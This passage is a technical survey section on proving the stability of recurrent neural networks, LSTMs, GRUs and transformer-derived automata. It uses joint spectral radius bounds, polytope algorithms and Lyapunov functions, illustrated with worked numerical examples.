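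Other methods describe the ReLU with constraints instead of listing its patterns. If a unit has sum $v$ and output $y$, the conditions $y \ge 0$, $y \ge v$ and $y(y - v) = 0$ all hold exactly when $y$ is the ReLU of $v$. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) uses this exact description to search for Lyapunov functions. Vahedi Noori and colleagues worked out every quadratic inequality that a layer of $n$ ReLU units satisfies. Their complete set has $2^n$ conditions, as many as there are patterns, so in practice they solve a relaxed version. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) notes, however, that constraints specific to ReLU give tighter guarantees than limits on its slope alone.

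Smooth functions such as tanh satisfy no polynomial equation, as Detailleur and colleagues point out, so polynomial conditions can only bound their outputs without determining them exactly. For example, the output of tanh lies between $-1$ and $1$, and also between zero and the input. Many outputs meet both conditions for the same input, and a proof based on these conditions has to hold for all of them.

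### Enclosing gated cells

Gated cells such as the LSTM and the GRU multiply their memory by numbers, called gates, that they compute afresh at every step. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, analysed a smaller relative of the GRU with the update

$$h' = (1 - f)\odot h + f \odot \tanh\!\big(R(f \odot h) + Wx + b\big) .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and the entries of the gate $f$ lie between zero and one because $f$ is the output of a sigmoid function. Each entry of the new state is therefore a weighted average of the old entry and a number between $-1$ and $1$. It follows that the box of states whose entries all lie between $-1$ and $1$ is invariant for all inputs and weights.

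A contraction rate takes more work. Consider a single unit with $R = 1.1$, whose gate has input weight 1, recurrent weight 0.386 and no bias. If inputs stay between $-1$ and $1$, the sum inside the gate is at most 1.386 in size, and the sigmoid keeps $f$ between 0.2 and 0.8. For any $v$, $\tanh(v)$ equals $sv$ for some $s$ between zero and one. The update therefore multiplies the old state by

$$m = (1 - f) + f\, s\, R\, f .$$

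To enclose $m$, we treat the gate inside the tanh as a separate number $f'$ with the same range. The largest multiplier is then $0.8 + 0.2 \times 1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.976$, at $f = 0.2$, $f' = 0.8$ and $s = 1$. The smallest is 0.2, so the cell contracts at a rate of 0.976. Keeping the two gate values equal would have given 0.904. In a GRU the two factors come from separate gates, and the same enclosure applies.

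With more units, $m$ becomes a matrix. It is linear in each gate value and each $s$ when the others are fixed, so it lies in the convex hull of the matrices at the extreme values. Since the hull and its corners have the same JSR, only the corners need analysis, but their number grows exponentially with the number of units. De Carli and colleagues avoid listing them by requiring only that the product of the gate's upper limit and the largest absolute row sum of $R$ be below one. For the single unit, this product is $0.8 \times 1.1 = 0.88$.

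The LSTM is harder because its cell state $c$ is not a weighted average. Its update is

$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot \tanh(\cdot), \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c') ,$$

where $f$, $i$ and $o$ are gates and the dot stands for a weighted sum of $x$ and $h$. Limits on the gates depend on $h$, which depends on $c$, which depends on the gates. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, break the circle by starting from the fact that $h$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$. This gives a first set of upper limits $\bar f$ and $\bar i$ for the gates and $\bar g$ for the tanh term. The cell state then has an invariant limit of

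$$\bar c = \frac{\bar i\,\bar g}{1 - \bar f} .$$

The limit on $c$ gives a smaller limit on $h$, and repeating the calculation with it tightens both. In a one-unit LSTM with all weights equal to one, no biases and inputs between $-1$ and $1$, every sum initially has magnitude at most 2. The gates are then at most 0.881 and the tanh term at most 0.964, so $\bar c$ is about 7.1. The next two rounds lower it to 6.3 and then 6.2.

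To test for incremental stability, Yoshihara and colleagues put these limits into a $2 \times 2$ matrix for each layer. The matrix bounds how much a difference between two runs in $c$ or $h$ can add to the difference in each at the next step. If its spectral radius is below one, the LSTM is incrementally stable. In the one-unit example, the spectral radius is about 3.3 even after the limits have settled, so the test cannot show that two runs converge, although the state is provably bounded.

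The LSTM may still be stable with a result of 3.3. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the conservatism of similar conditions for the GRU to worst-case norms and to slope limits that hold everywhere. For example, the matrix for the one-unit LSTM combines limits that are each correct but that no single state reaches all at once. It combines the highest gate value, 0.87, with the steepest slope of the sigmoid, 0.25, although the sigmoid has that slope only when its value is 0.5. It also combines a cell state of 6.2 with the maximum slope of tanh, although tanh is almost flat at that value.

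The choice of norm matters here too. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) replaces an earlier Euclidean condition with one based on the largest entry. It also shows that a stack of LSTM layers is input-to-state stable if every layer meets the new condition.

### Keeping the nonlinearity

Deidda and colleagues define the JSR directly for nonlinear maps, which avoids linearising them. Their definition replaces the matrix products in the usual one with compositions of maps. As with matrices, a bounded family of suitable maps is stable if and only if its JSR is below one.

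The maps must be continuous and act on a *cone*, such as the vectors with no negative entries. They must also be *subhomogeneous*, which means that multiplying the state by $\lambda \ge 1$ multiplies the output by at most $\lambda$. The bounds below also need the maps to be *order-preserving*, so that raising entries of the state never lowers an entry of the output. Recurrent networks of the form

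$$h' = Ah + \phi(Bh) + b$$

satisfy all this if their weights and biases are non-negative and the activation $\phi$ is increasing, concave and non-negative. The two-unit ReLU network above does not, because its weight of $-2$ makes one unit suppress the other. Replacing $W$ by $|W|$ removes the problem at the cost already described.

Deidda and colleagues bound the nonlinear JSR by comparing each map with its behaviour very close to zero and very far from it. The one-unit map $h' = 0.5h + \tanh(h)$, for example, acts like $1.5h$ near zero and like $0.5h$ for large $h$, so its JSR lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Every positive state settles at about 1.92, neither decaying to zero nor growing without limit, so the JSR is exactly one.

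With a non-zero bias, the upper bound becomes infinite. The bias pushes the state away from zero, so decay to zero cannot be proved, but the state can still remain bounded. Boundedness depends on how the system behaves at large states. For a finite list of maps, it is enough that the versions of the maps that apply far from zero have a JSR below one. With a bias of 0.2 in the example, $h' \le 0.5h + 1.2$, so the interval from 0 to 2.4 is invariant.

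Searching through repeating patterns for a lower bound also carries over, with a restriction. *The Berger-Wang Formula for Order-Preserving Homogeneous Maps on Cones* (Lins and Peperko, 2025) covers maps that scale exactly with the state, on cones with finitely many edges. It proves that the rates of repeating patterns come arbitrarily close to the JSR if the family of maps is bounded and equicontinuous, which roughly means that no map in it is much more abrupt than the others. Any finite family of continuous maps meets this condition. The paper also gives an infinite family that does not, for which every repeating pattern has a rate of one half while the JSR is one.

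### Transformers and extracted automata

A transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token it has read. This cache grows with the input, so there is no fixed-size state for a transition matrix to multiply. To use the JSR, one must first extract a finite model from the transformer. This is usually a *weighted automaton*, which has a starting vector, one matrix per token and a final vector. Multiplying the starting vector by each token's matrix in text order, and then by the final vector, gives a number for each string, so the automaton is a switched linear system with a readout.

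Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar form in a model's outputs. Their table has a row for every possible history and a column for every possible continuation and next token. Each entry is the model's *logit*, its score for that next token. If the table has rank $d$, every row is a linear combination of $d$ basis rows, and the $d$ coefficients can serve as the state. Adding a token to the history moves the model to another row, whose coefficients depend linearly on the old ones, so there is one matrix per token at each position in the text. They prove that a language model over sequences of fixed length has such a form if and only if its logit tables have rank at most $d$.

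The theorem cannot give a long-run bound because it covers only a fixed length and the matrices may change at every position. We could multiply the state by any nonzero factor at each step and adjust the matrices to compensate, without changing the predictions. We therefore cannot infer anything about the predictions from the state's growth alone.

Real models also have low rank only approximately. In the transformer OLMo-7b, Golowich and colleagues found that the $i$-th singular value of the table falls roughly as $i^{-0.54}$. An exponent above one half means that a fixed rank can achieve a fixed average accuracy however large the table grows. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), reports the average error on the smaller OLMo2-1b, with histories and continuations of 1 to 20 tokens. The error fell roughly as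 the rank to the power $-0.1$, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. These are averages over text the model is likely to produce, and an attacker can choose text where the error is much larger.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, build an automaton in two stages. They first rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrence. Attention returns a weighted average of the stored values, where each weight depends on how well the stored key matches the current query. A recurrence can update this average one token at a time if it also stores the logarithm of the total weight. (The published formulas divide by the total weight once too often, because the update already produces the average.)

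The recurrence is exact for only one query. Each new token brings a new query, and the pass over the text has to start again. In a single layer without position information, the query depends only on the current token, so a fixed-size state could hold a separate average for each token in the vocabulary. This does not work in deeper layers, because the query there depends on the whole history.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tabulate the recurrence's output for every prefix and suffix of up to $\theta$ tokens. A singular value decomposition keeps the $r$ strongest directions of the table, which become the automaton's state. A second table, with one token inserted between prefix and suffix, gives that token's matrix. If the first table has rank exactly $r$, the automaton is exact for strings of up to $\theta$ tokens. Otherwise, the error on those strings is at most the low-rank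 approximation error times a polynomial in $\theta$, $r$ and the vocabulary size. Neither guarantee covers longer strings, though these may be improbable.

The table grows exponentially with $\theta$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\theta = 2$, it has about 2.5 billion rows. The method has not yet been run on a real transformer.

An extracted automaton can also be accurate on short strings but differ from the true function in stability. Suppose the true function returns 1 for every string, and the automaton multiplies its output by 0.999 per token. Its error at 10 tokens is under 1 per cent, but its JSR is below 1, so its output decays towards zero while the true function stays constant. An automaton that multiplies by 1.001 instead is about as accurate at 10 tokens but returns about 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*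 (2024), an earlier study that extracted simpler automata, separates two reasons why the result can differ from the intended language: the transformer learned the wrong language, or the automaton misrepresents the transformer. A stability certificate must rule out the second problem.

### Translation errors that invalidate a certificate

Many networks rescale a vector to a standard length between layers, but simplified models often omit this normalisation, as the one-layer transformer of Agarwal and colleagues does. Rescaling a vector of length 0.01 to length one multiplies it by 100, and small differences perpendicular to the vector grow by the same factor. A loop that contracts differences at a rate of 0.9 without normalisation could therefore expand them 90-fold with it. A faithful translation includes the normalisation and limits this expansion using either a proven lower limit on the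 length of the incoming vector or the small constant that most implementations add to the denominator.

A stability certificate may not hold if the inputs in use exceed the range it was computed for. The gated unit above passed its test with a product of 0.88 for inputs between $-1$ and $1$. If inputs reach 3, the sum inside the gate can reach 3.386, the gate can reach 0.967, and the product becomes 1.064. The contraction certificate then no longer applies, although the state still stays between $-1$ and $1$. For an LSTM, even the bound on the cell state depends on the input range. Clipping every input to the certified range before it enters the network keeps the certificate valid.

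Linearising at a single point does not bound the contraction rate over a whole region. With zero input, the one-unit LSTM above stays at zero, and small disturbances there shrink by a factor of 0.75 per step. Under a constant input of one, the cell state settles near 6.2, where disturbances shrink more slowly, by a factor of about 0.87 per step. A valid bound has to cover the *Jacobian*, the matrix of slopes, at every state in the region and every allowed input. Deidda and colleagues note that this family of Jacobians is usually infinite, and that its JSR gives only an upper bound because many sequences of Jacobians can never occur.

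## Bounding the joint spectral radius from below and above

Once a network is represented as a list of matrices, its stability depends on whether their joint spectral radius (JSR) is below 1. The usual approach is to compute lower and upper bounds on the JSR. An upper bound below 1 proves stability, and a lower bound of 1 or more rules it out. If the lower bound is below 1 but the upper bound is not, the bounds don't determine whether the network is stable.

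### Two bounds from products of one length

Fix a length $k$ and form every product of $k$ modes. For any such product $P$,

$$\rho(P)^{1/k} \;\le\; \rho(A_1,\dots,A_M) \;\le\; \max_{Q}\ \|Q\|^{1/k},$$

where $Q$ runs over all products of length $k$. The left side holds because a switching signal can repeat $P$ forever, and the state can then grow by a factor of $\rho(P)^{1/k}$ per step. The right side holds because any long product splits into blocks of length $k$, and no block can stretch a state by more than the largest norm.

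Mejstrik (2018), in *Improved invariant polytope algorithm and applications*, points out that a single product gives a valid lower bound, but an upper bound requires the norms of all products of the chosen length. Missing even one product can therefore make the upper bound false, but can only weaken the lower bound.

The upper bounds converge to the JSR by definition. The *Berger-Wang theorem*, in its usual form, says that for a bounded collection the lower bounds come arbitrarily close to it too:

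$$\rho(A_1,\dots,A_M) = \limsup_{k\to\infty}\ \max_{P}\ \rho(P)^{1/k} .$$

Cicone (2015) recounts in *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* that Daubechies and Lagarias conjectured this in 1992 and that Berger and Wang proved it almost immediately. The formula needs a limit superior because the lower bounds can rise and fall with $k$, as they do for the golden-ratio pair from the first section. The table uses $a = 0.6$ and the *maximum-row-sum norm*, which adds the absolute values in each row and takes the largest total. This matrix norm is induced by measuring a state by its largest entry in absolute value.

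| Length $k$ | Products | Best lower bound at this length | Row-sum upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.600 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.971 | 1.039 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.931 | 1.026 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.971 | 1.009 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.949 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.971 | 0.997 |

Without the factor $a$, the largest row sums are the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21, so the last entry is $0.6 \times 21^{1/6} = 0.997$. The lower bound dips at odd lengths because the modes can alternate perfectly only in sequences of even length.

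The row-sum norm thus proves stability only at length six, using 64 products. The Euclidean norm proves it at length one, using two products, and gives the exact JSR of 0.971. Longer products make up for a poor norm slowly, because the $k$-th root shrinks the constant factor between two norms only gradually. The row-sum bound needs length 16 and 65,536 products to come within 1 per cent of the true JSR. Improving the norm is therefore usually better than lengthening the products.

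With $M$ modes, there are $M^k$ products of length $k$. *Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares* (2007) describes Maesumi's result that about $M^k/k$ of them are enough for the lower bound, because moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves its spectral radius unchanged. For ten modes and length ten, that is still about a billion products.

### Pruning products that cannot matter

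Gripenberg's 1996 algorithm avoids most of this work with *branch-and-bound*, a search that abandons a group of candidates once a bound shows that none can matter. *Switching systems with dwell time* (2019) describes the search as a tree in which each node is a product and its children add one more mode. The algorithm keeps the best lower bound found so far, $\lambda$, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If a product $P$ of length $k$ has $\|P\|^{1/k} < \lambda + \varepsilon$, the algorithm deletes $P$ and everything below it. When no nodes are left, the JSR lies between $\lambda$ and $\lambda + \varepsilon$.

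Deleting a whole branch is safe, even though a product further down could have a larger norm. If we follow any switching signal down the tree until it reaches a deleted product, then start again from the top with the next mode, we split the signal into deleted products, perhaps with a short remainder. Each deleted product grows by a factor of less than $\lambda + \varepsilon$ per step, so the long-run growth rate of the whole signal cannot exceed $\lambda + \varepsilon$.

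To prove a bound below one for the golden-ratio pair at $a = 0.6$, we can delete every product whose norm is below one. At length three, these are the products whose largest row sum, again ignoring the factor $a$, is below $1/0.6^3 = 4.63$. The four products that begin by applying the same mode twice have a largest row sum of 4, so we delete them. The other four have a largest row sum of 5, so we keep them. At length six the threshold is 21.4 and no remaining product has a row sum above 21, so the search ends. It computes 8 of the 64 products of length six, and 38 of the 126 products up to length six.

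The algorithm always stops if the tolerance is positive, but the amount of computation rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks, because the algorithm keeps every product close to the maximum. Mejstrik finds that it works well when the lower bound may be 5 per cent below the upper one, and that smaller tolerances usually produce too many products. Guglielmi and Maiale (2024), in *Gripenberg-like algorithm for the lower spectral radius*, propose an improved version and extend the method to the slowest growth that any switching signal can achieve, which is relevant when a controller may choose the modes.

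Mejstrik's modified version of Gripenberg's algorithm searches more aggressively but gives no upper bound. At each length, it keeps a fixed number of products with the largest norms and the same number with the smallest, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. In 100 tests with eight random $8\times 8$ matrices, it found the fastest-growing product every time in about 5 seconds, while Gripenberg's original took 82 seconds. Exhaustive search found that product in only 74 per cent of the tests after 180 seconds. Surprisingly, keeping only the products with the largest norms works very badly, and why the mixture does so well is an open question.

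The modified search fails on some inputs. Mejstrik gives a pair of $2\times 2$ matrices whose fastest-growing product has length 119 and a rate of 1.01179, but the modified search stops at 1.01130. If we divided both matrices by 1.0115, it would report a lower bound of 0.9998 for a system whose JSR is 1.0003. A lower bound below one is therefore not evidence of stability by itself, however thorough the search.

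### Building a norm from the fastest product

The *invariant polytope algorithm*, which Nicola Guglielmi and Vladimir Protasov developed in several papers from 2013 to 2016, constructs a norm to suit the matrices. A norm is fixed by its unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most one, and any polytope that is symmetric about zero and has a non-empty interior can serve as that ball. The algorithm builds the polytope as follows:

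1. Search short products for the one that grows fastest per step, and call its rate $\lambda$.
2. Divide every mode by $\lambda$, so that the chosen product has spectral radius one.
3. Take the product's *leading eigenvector*, the one for its largest eigenvalue, and apply the factors of the product one at a time. The points the vector visits, together with their negatives, are the first vertices.
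4. Apply every scaled mode to every vertex, and add each image that lies outside the polytope as a new vertex.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are no new vertices.

If the process stops, every scaled mode maps the polytope into itself. Each original mode therefore has norm at most $\lambda$ in the norm that the polytope defines, so $\lambda$ is an upper bound on the JSR. It is also a lower bound, because it is the rate of an actual product, so the JSR equals $\lambda$.

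The golden-ratio pair needs only one round. The fastest product is $A_1A_2$, with rate $1.618a$. Once divided by this rate, each mode adds one entry of the state to the other, then divides both entries by 1.618. The leading eigenvector is $(1.618, 1)$, which the second scaled mode takes to $(1, 1.618)$ and the first takes back. That leaves only two images to test, $(1.618, 0.618)$ and $(0.618, 1.618)$.

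For matrices with no negative entries, the algorithm can count a non-negative point as inside if no entry exceeds the matching entry of some point in the polytope. Here $(1.618, 0.618)$ is no larger than $(1.618, 1)$, the other image is inside by symmetry, and the algorithm stops. Reflected into all four quadrants, the region is the octagon

$$|h_1| \le 1.618, \qquad |h_2| \le 1.618, \qquad |h_1| + |h_2| \le 2.618 .$$

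The first scaled mode replaces $h_1$ by $(h_1 + h_2)/1.618$, which is at most $2.618/1.618 = 1.618$ in size, and $h_2$ by $h_2/1.618$, which is at most 1. Their sizes add up to at most 2.618, so the new state is still in the octagon. At $a = 0.6$ the original modes map the octagon into a copy of itself scaled by 0.971. The Euclidean circle gave the same rate, but we had to guess that norm.

Deidda and colleagues adapt the procedure to the order-preserving nonlinear maps described earlier. They replace the convex hull with the union of the boxes below the vertices. For the golden-ratio pair, the boxes below $(1.618, 1)$ and $(1, 1.618)$ form an L-shaped region that the scaled modes also map into itself. Their algorithm also gives the exact value if it stops.

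### When the polytope keeps growing

*Invariant polytopes of linear operators with applications to regularity of wavelets* (2015) shows that, for matrices that share no invariant subspace, the algorithm stops if and only if the starting product is *dominant* and its leading eigenvalue is unique and simple. A product is dominant if, after scaling, all other products, except its powers and cyclic rearrangements of its factors, have spectral radii below some fixed number less than one. The paper reports that the algorithm stopped in every experiment with random matrices and with matrices from applications.

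A wrong guess in step 1 violates the condition. Suppose someone starts the algorithm for the golden-ratio pair from $A_1$ and $A_2$ separately, each with rate $a$, and misses their product. Mejstrik shows that a badly chosen order of testing then adds the vertices $(n,1)$ and $(1,n)$ for every $n$, so the polytope grows without limit. Each scaled product used has spectral radius one, so checking the spectral radii would not reveal the mistake. Mejstrik reports that in all but artificial cases, a faster product soon appeared and the algorithm could restart from it.

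Ties also cause trouble. If two unrelated products share the highest rate, the algorithm has to start from the eigenvectors of both, and their relative lengths can determine whether it stops. In Mejstrik's example with three $5\times 5$ matrices, the algorithm stopped after four rounds when one starting vector was scaled to nine tenths of its length, but never stopped without that scaling.

A complex leading eigenvalue makes the images rotate. If the rotation angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, a single point produces infinitely many new vertices. *Elliptic polytopes and invariant norms of linear operators* (2021) handles this case by using ellipses in place of vertices. This matters for recurrent networks because weights of mixed sign can easily rotate the state.

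Mejstrik and Reif (2023), in *Hybrid approach to the joint spectral radius computation*, extend the algorithm to cases where it would otherwise run forever. They treat all powers of a product as a single node, an idea taken from an older tree algorithm. In one example, a pair of $3\times 3$ matrices, the fastest product has two leading eigenvalues, 1 and $-1$, so the original algorithm cannot stop. The hybrid method finds the points that the repeated images approach and bounds the distance of any image from them. In the polytope's norm, these limit points have length at most 0.982, and the distances are far smaller than the remaining margin below 1. The infinite family of images therefore fits inside a polytope with six vertices and their mirror images.

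Some sets of matrices, such as those of Hare and colleagues, have no fastest product, so no starting guess can work. But a stability proof needs only an upper bound on the JSR that is below one. Mejstrik's algorithm lets the user multiply the scaled matrices by a factor $\delta$ slightly below one. It then stops whenever the JSR is below $\lambda/\delta$, even if the guess was wrong or several products tie for fastest, and returns $\lambda/\delta$ as the upper bound. With $\lambda = 0.971$ and $\delta = 0.98$, the bound is 0.991, which proves stability. Mejstrik recommends a $\delta$ of about 0.97 for large matrices, for which the exact version would probably not finish.

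### Running times and the size of real layers

Mejstrik tested an improved version of the algorithm on a desktop computer and found it about three times as fast as the original on a single thread. The times below are medians over 20 runs.

| Matrices | Number | Dimension | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mixed signs | 2 | 10 | exact in 5 seconds |
| Random, mixed signs | 2 | 20 | exact in 5,000 seconds |
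| Random, mixed signs, $\delta = 0.99$ | 2 | 20 | 800 seconds |
| Random, non-negative, no forced zeros | 2 | 2,000 | exact in 35 seconds |
| Zeros and ones, from coding theory | 256 | 8 | exact for one set, nearly exact for another |
| Zeros and ones, from coding theory | 256 | 16 | no exact value in reasonable time |

A few runs took so much longer than the rest that the average times for exact computation were roughly 100 times the medians. At dimension 25, computing the result for a random pair of matrices took about a weekend. Adding modes also slows the computation, because every vertex produces one image per mode. With about 100 matrices or more, the original algorithm would probably never reach its third round. The improved version tests only the most promising images in each round and postpones the others.

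The hybrid method has been tested less. Mejstrik and Reif tested a simpler variant that checks finite branches of the tree, with 20 runs at each dimension. It consistently produced polytopes with fewer vertices, but was worth the extra work only for larger matrices, above roughly dimension 12.

These sizes are small next to real network layers. A ReLU network with only eight units can need 256 matrices of dimension 8, one for each activation pattern. A layer with 20 units can have over a million patterns, even though dimension 20 is manageable for a pair of matrices. A language model with a separate matrix for each of 50,000 tokens is also out of reach, because a polytope with 10,000 vertices would have 500 million images to test in one round, and most tests require solving a linear program.

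Shared structure among the matrices can make the JSR of a large layer tractable to compute. If a single change of coordinates makes all the matrices block-triangular, the JSR is the largest of the JSRs of the diagonal blocks. When the transition matrices are diagonal, as in Mamba, each block is a single number, so the JSR is the largest absolute value on any diagonal and can be found without a search, however many channels there are.

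Another option is to replace every entry by its absolute value, as in the ReLU bound earlier. This gives non-negative matrices, for which the algorithm can handle dimensions in the thousands, but positive and negative terms no longer cancel, so a stable layer may fail the test.

### Choosing a method

*JSR* (Vankeerberghen, Hendrickx and Jungers, 2014) describes a free MATLAB toolbox with fourteen methods and a function that chooses among them. The function checks for non-negative entries and then for a block-triangular form. If it finds neither, it runs Gripenberg's algorithm, tries to improve the upper bound with an ellipsoidal norm found by semidefinite programming, and passes the fastest-growing product to a polytope method. On two $7\times 7$ matrices from wavelet theory, this took under two minutes and left a gap of about 0.00002 between the bounds. A later release, which Jungers documents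 in *The JSR toolbox*, can also decide whether the JSR is zero, in which case the state no longer depends on its starting value after a fixed number of steps.

That order makes sense for networks too. Structure comes first because it can remove most of the problem. A norm test on single modes takes so little compute that it can be tried on almost any layer. When there are few modes, Gripenberg's algorithm with a loose tolerance is useful because it gives both bounds and a starting product. The polytope algorithm is worth the computation when 1 still lies between the bounds and the matrices are small or non-negative.

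An analyst who wants a certificate needs the norm itself as well as the value. Kozyakin (2025), in *Notes on simplifying the construction of Barabanov norms*, considers Mejstrik's package, called t-toolboxes, probably the most developed software for the JSR, but notes that it requires commercial MATLAB and that extracting a norm takes extra work. The paper supplies Python code for a method that needs no starting product. Given any norm, it finds the most and the least by which the best choice of mode can stretch a state:

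$$\rho^+ = \max_{h \ne 0}\ \frac{\max_i \|A_i h\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad \rho^- = \min_{h \ne 0}\ \frac{\max_i \|A_i h\|}{\|h\|} .$$

The JSR lies between these two bounds. It is at least $\rho^-$ because every state has some mode that stretches it by at least that factor. The method then picks a number $\gamma$ between the bounds, replaces the norm with the larger of $\|h\|$ and $\max_i \|A_i h\|/\gamma$, and repeats. The bounds never get worse, and if the matrices share no invariant subspace, they converge to the JSR.

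For the golden-ratio pair at $a = 0.6$, the Euclidean norm gives an initial lower bound of 0.424 and an initial upper bound of 0.971. The lower bound comes from the state $(1,-1)$, which both modes shorten to 0.424 of its length. The upper bound is already exact, so further rounds only have to raise the lower one. The method is best suited to small dimensions because it compares norms in every direction.

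### Reading a gap that will not close

When the bounds stop improving, the behaviour of $(u_k/\lambda)^k$ as $k$ grows can show which one is loose, where $u_k$ is the upper bound from products of length $k$ and $\lambda$ is the best lower bound so far. If the matrices share no invariant subspace and $\lambda$ equals the JSR, this ratio stays bounded, because only the choice of norm separates the two bounds. For the golden-ratio pair in the row-sum norm, it settles near 1.17. If $\lambda$ is too low, the ratio eventually grows geometrically, which means the search has missed a product with a higher growth rate.

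A missed product may be long. Mejstrik found that fastest products with more than 30 factors are not uncommon even for random pairs of $2\times 2$ matrices. In one simple family of pairs, the fastest product can be arbitrarily long. More computing time may therefore improve the lower bound considerably, but not if no product attains the JSR. *Auerbach bases, projection constants, and the joint spectral radius of principal submatrices* (2025) warns that many successful algorithms assume that a fastest product exists and is unique.

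Slow growth of $(u_k/\lambda)^k$, roughly like a power of $k$, suggests that the matrices share an invariant subspace. The powers of $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ from the first section grow this way. Splitting the matrices into blocks is then better than computing longer products. Vankeerberghen and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that finds every such subspace, but if reordering the coordinates is enough to reveal the blocks, a fast test will find them.

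Rounding errors can also leave a small gap. Mejstrik's implementation adds a vertex even if it lies slightly inside the polytope, because the computed norm is not exact. For some of the coding matrices, this left an uncertainty of $10^{-10}$. Mejstrik (2022) later combined numerical and symbolic computation in *The finiteness conjecture for 3 × 3 binary matrices* to prove automatically that every pair of $3\times 3$ matrices of zeros and ones has a product that attains the JSR.

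Stability can sometimes be decided without closing the gap between the lower and upper bounds. If the bounds are 0.80 and 0.95, the system is stable, and closing the gap would only give a more precise contraction rate. If they are 1.02 and 1.10, the system is not stable under arbitrary switching, and the sequence of modes responsible can be read from the matrix product that gives the lower bound. That sequence may never occur if the state helps to select the modes, so the next step is to check whether it can.

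A lower bound of 0.995 and an upper bound of 1.005 leave stability undecided, but closing the gap may not be worth the effort. Even if the JSR were 0.995, a norm with that contraction rate would give an invariant ball of radius $200b$, where $b$ bounds what each input adds, and that is often too large to be useful. Multiplying every transition matrix by 0.95 scales both bounds by 0.95, and the new upper bound of 0.955 proves stability. If the upper bound came from the norms of single modes, the radius falls to about $22b$. The scaling also makes the model forget earlier inputs faster.

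## Finding a Lyapunov function

The polytope algorithm becomes slow when there are many modes or the dimension is high. Another approach is to fix a family of functions and use an optimiser to search it for a common Lyapunov function. This makes the amount of computation easier to predict, but the search can fail on a stable system if the family contains no suitable function.

### Quadratic functions

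The usual starting point is $V(h) = h^{\top} P h$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix that is *positive definite*, meaning that $V(h)$ is positive for every non-zero state. The square root of $V$ is then a norm, and its unit ball is an ellipsoid. Every mode shrinks this norm by a factor of at least $\gamma$ if

$$A_i^{\top} P A_i \preceq \gamma^2 P \qquad (i = 1, \dots, M),$$

where $X \preceq Y$ means that $h^{\top} X h \le h^{\top} Y h$ for every $h$.

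Once we fix $\gamma$, each condition is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), in which the unknown entries of $P$ appear only to the first power. The matrices that satisfy a set of LMIs form a convex set. We can therefore use a solver for *semidefinite programs*, the convex problems built from LMIs, to find a suitable $P$ efficiently or determine that none exists.

Analysts cannot find $\gamma$ and $P$ together in a single solver run, because $\gamma^2$ multiplies $P$, so they use bisection. They start with an interval that contains the smallest feasible $\gamma$ and test its midpoint, then keep the lower half if the solver finds a $P$ and the upper half if it does not. Ten tests shrink the interval about a thousandfold. If the goal is only to prove stability, one successful test with $\gamma$ slightly below 1 is enough.

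Anyone can check the resulting $P$ with one eigenvalue calculation per mode. For a model with inputs, if each input adds at most $b$ in the norm defined by $P$, the ellipsoid of radius $R = b/(1-\gamma)$ is invariant, and inside it the $i$-th entry of the state has absolute value at most $R\sqrt{(P^{-1})_{ii}}$.

### A stable pair that fails the quadratic test

For a single stable matrix, a suitable $P$ always exists. For two matrices it may not. Take

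$$A_1 = 0.8\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = 0.8\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A_1$ copies the first entry of the state into both positions, and $A_2$ does the same with the second entry but flips the sign of one copy. Both then multiply by 0.8. If we measure a state by its largest absolute entry, the unit ball is the box $|h_1|, |h_2| \le 1$ and each mode has norm 0.8, so the JSR is at most 0.8. It is exactly 0.8 because $A_1$ alone has spectral radius 0.8.

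Now try any quadratic function, with

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}p & q\\ q & r\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A_1$ takes the state $(1,0)$ to $0.8(1,1)$, which changes $V$ from $p$ to $0.64(p+2q+r)$. $A_2$ takes $(0,1)$ to $0.8(1,-1)$, which changes $V$ from $r$ to $0.64(p-2q+r)$. A rate of $\gamma$ therefore requires

$$0.64(p+2q+r) \le \gamma^2 p, \qquad 0.64(p-2q+r) \le \gamma^2 r .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $1.28(p+r) \le \gamma^2(p+r)$, so $\gamma$ is at least $0.8\sqrt2 \approx 1.131$ for every $P$. The Euclidean norm achieves this value. The best quadratic bound is therefore above 1, even though the system's state shrinks by a fifth at every step in the right norm.

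The error has a limit. Debauche (2024), in *Path-Complete and Neural Lyapunov Functions*, derives it from John's ellipsoid theorem. For any convex body in $n$ dimensions that is symmetric about zero, the theorem provides an ellipsoid that fits inside the body and covers it when enlarged by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Suppose every mode shrinks states at a rate close to the JSR in some norm, and replace that norm's unit ball with the ellipsoid. The two ways of measuring length differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt n$, so in the ellipsoidal norm one step multiplies length by at most about $\sqrt n$ times the JSR. If $\gamma_Q$ is the best quadratic bound, then

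$$\frac{\gamma_Q}{\sqrt n} \le \rho(A_1,\dots,A_M) \le \gamma_Q .$$

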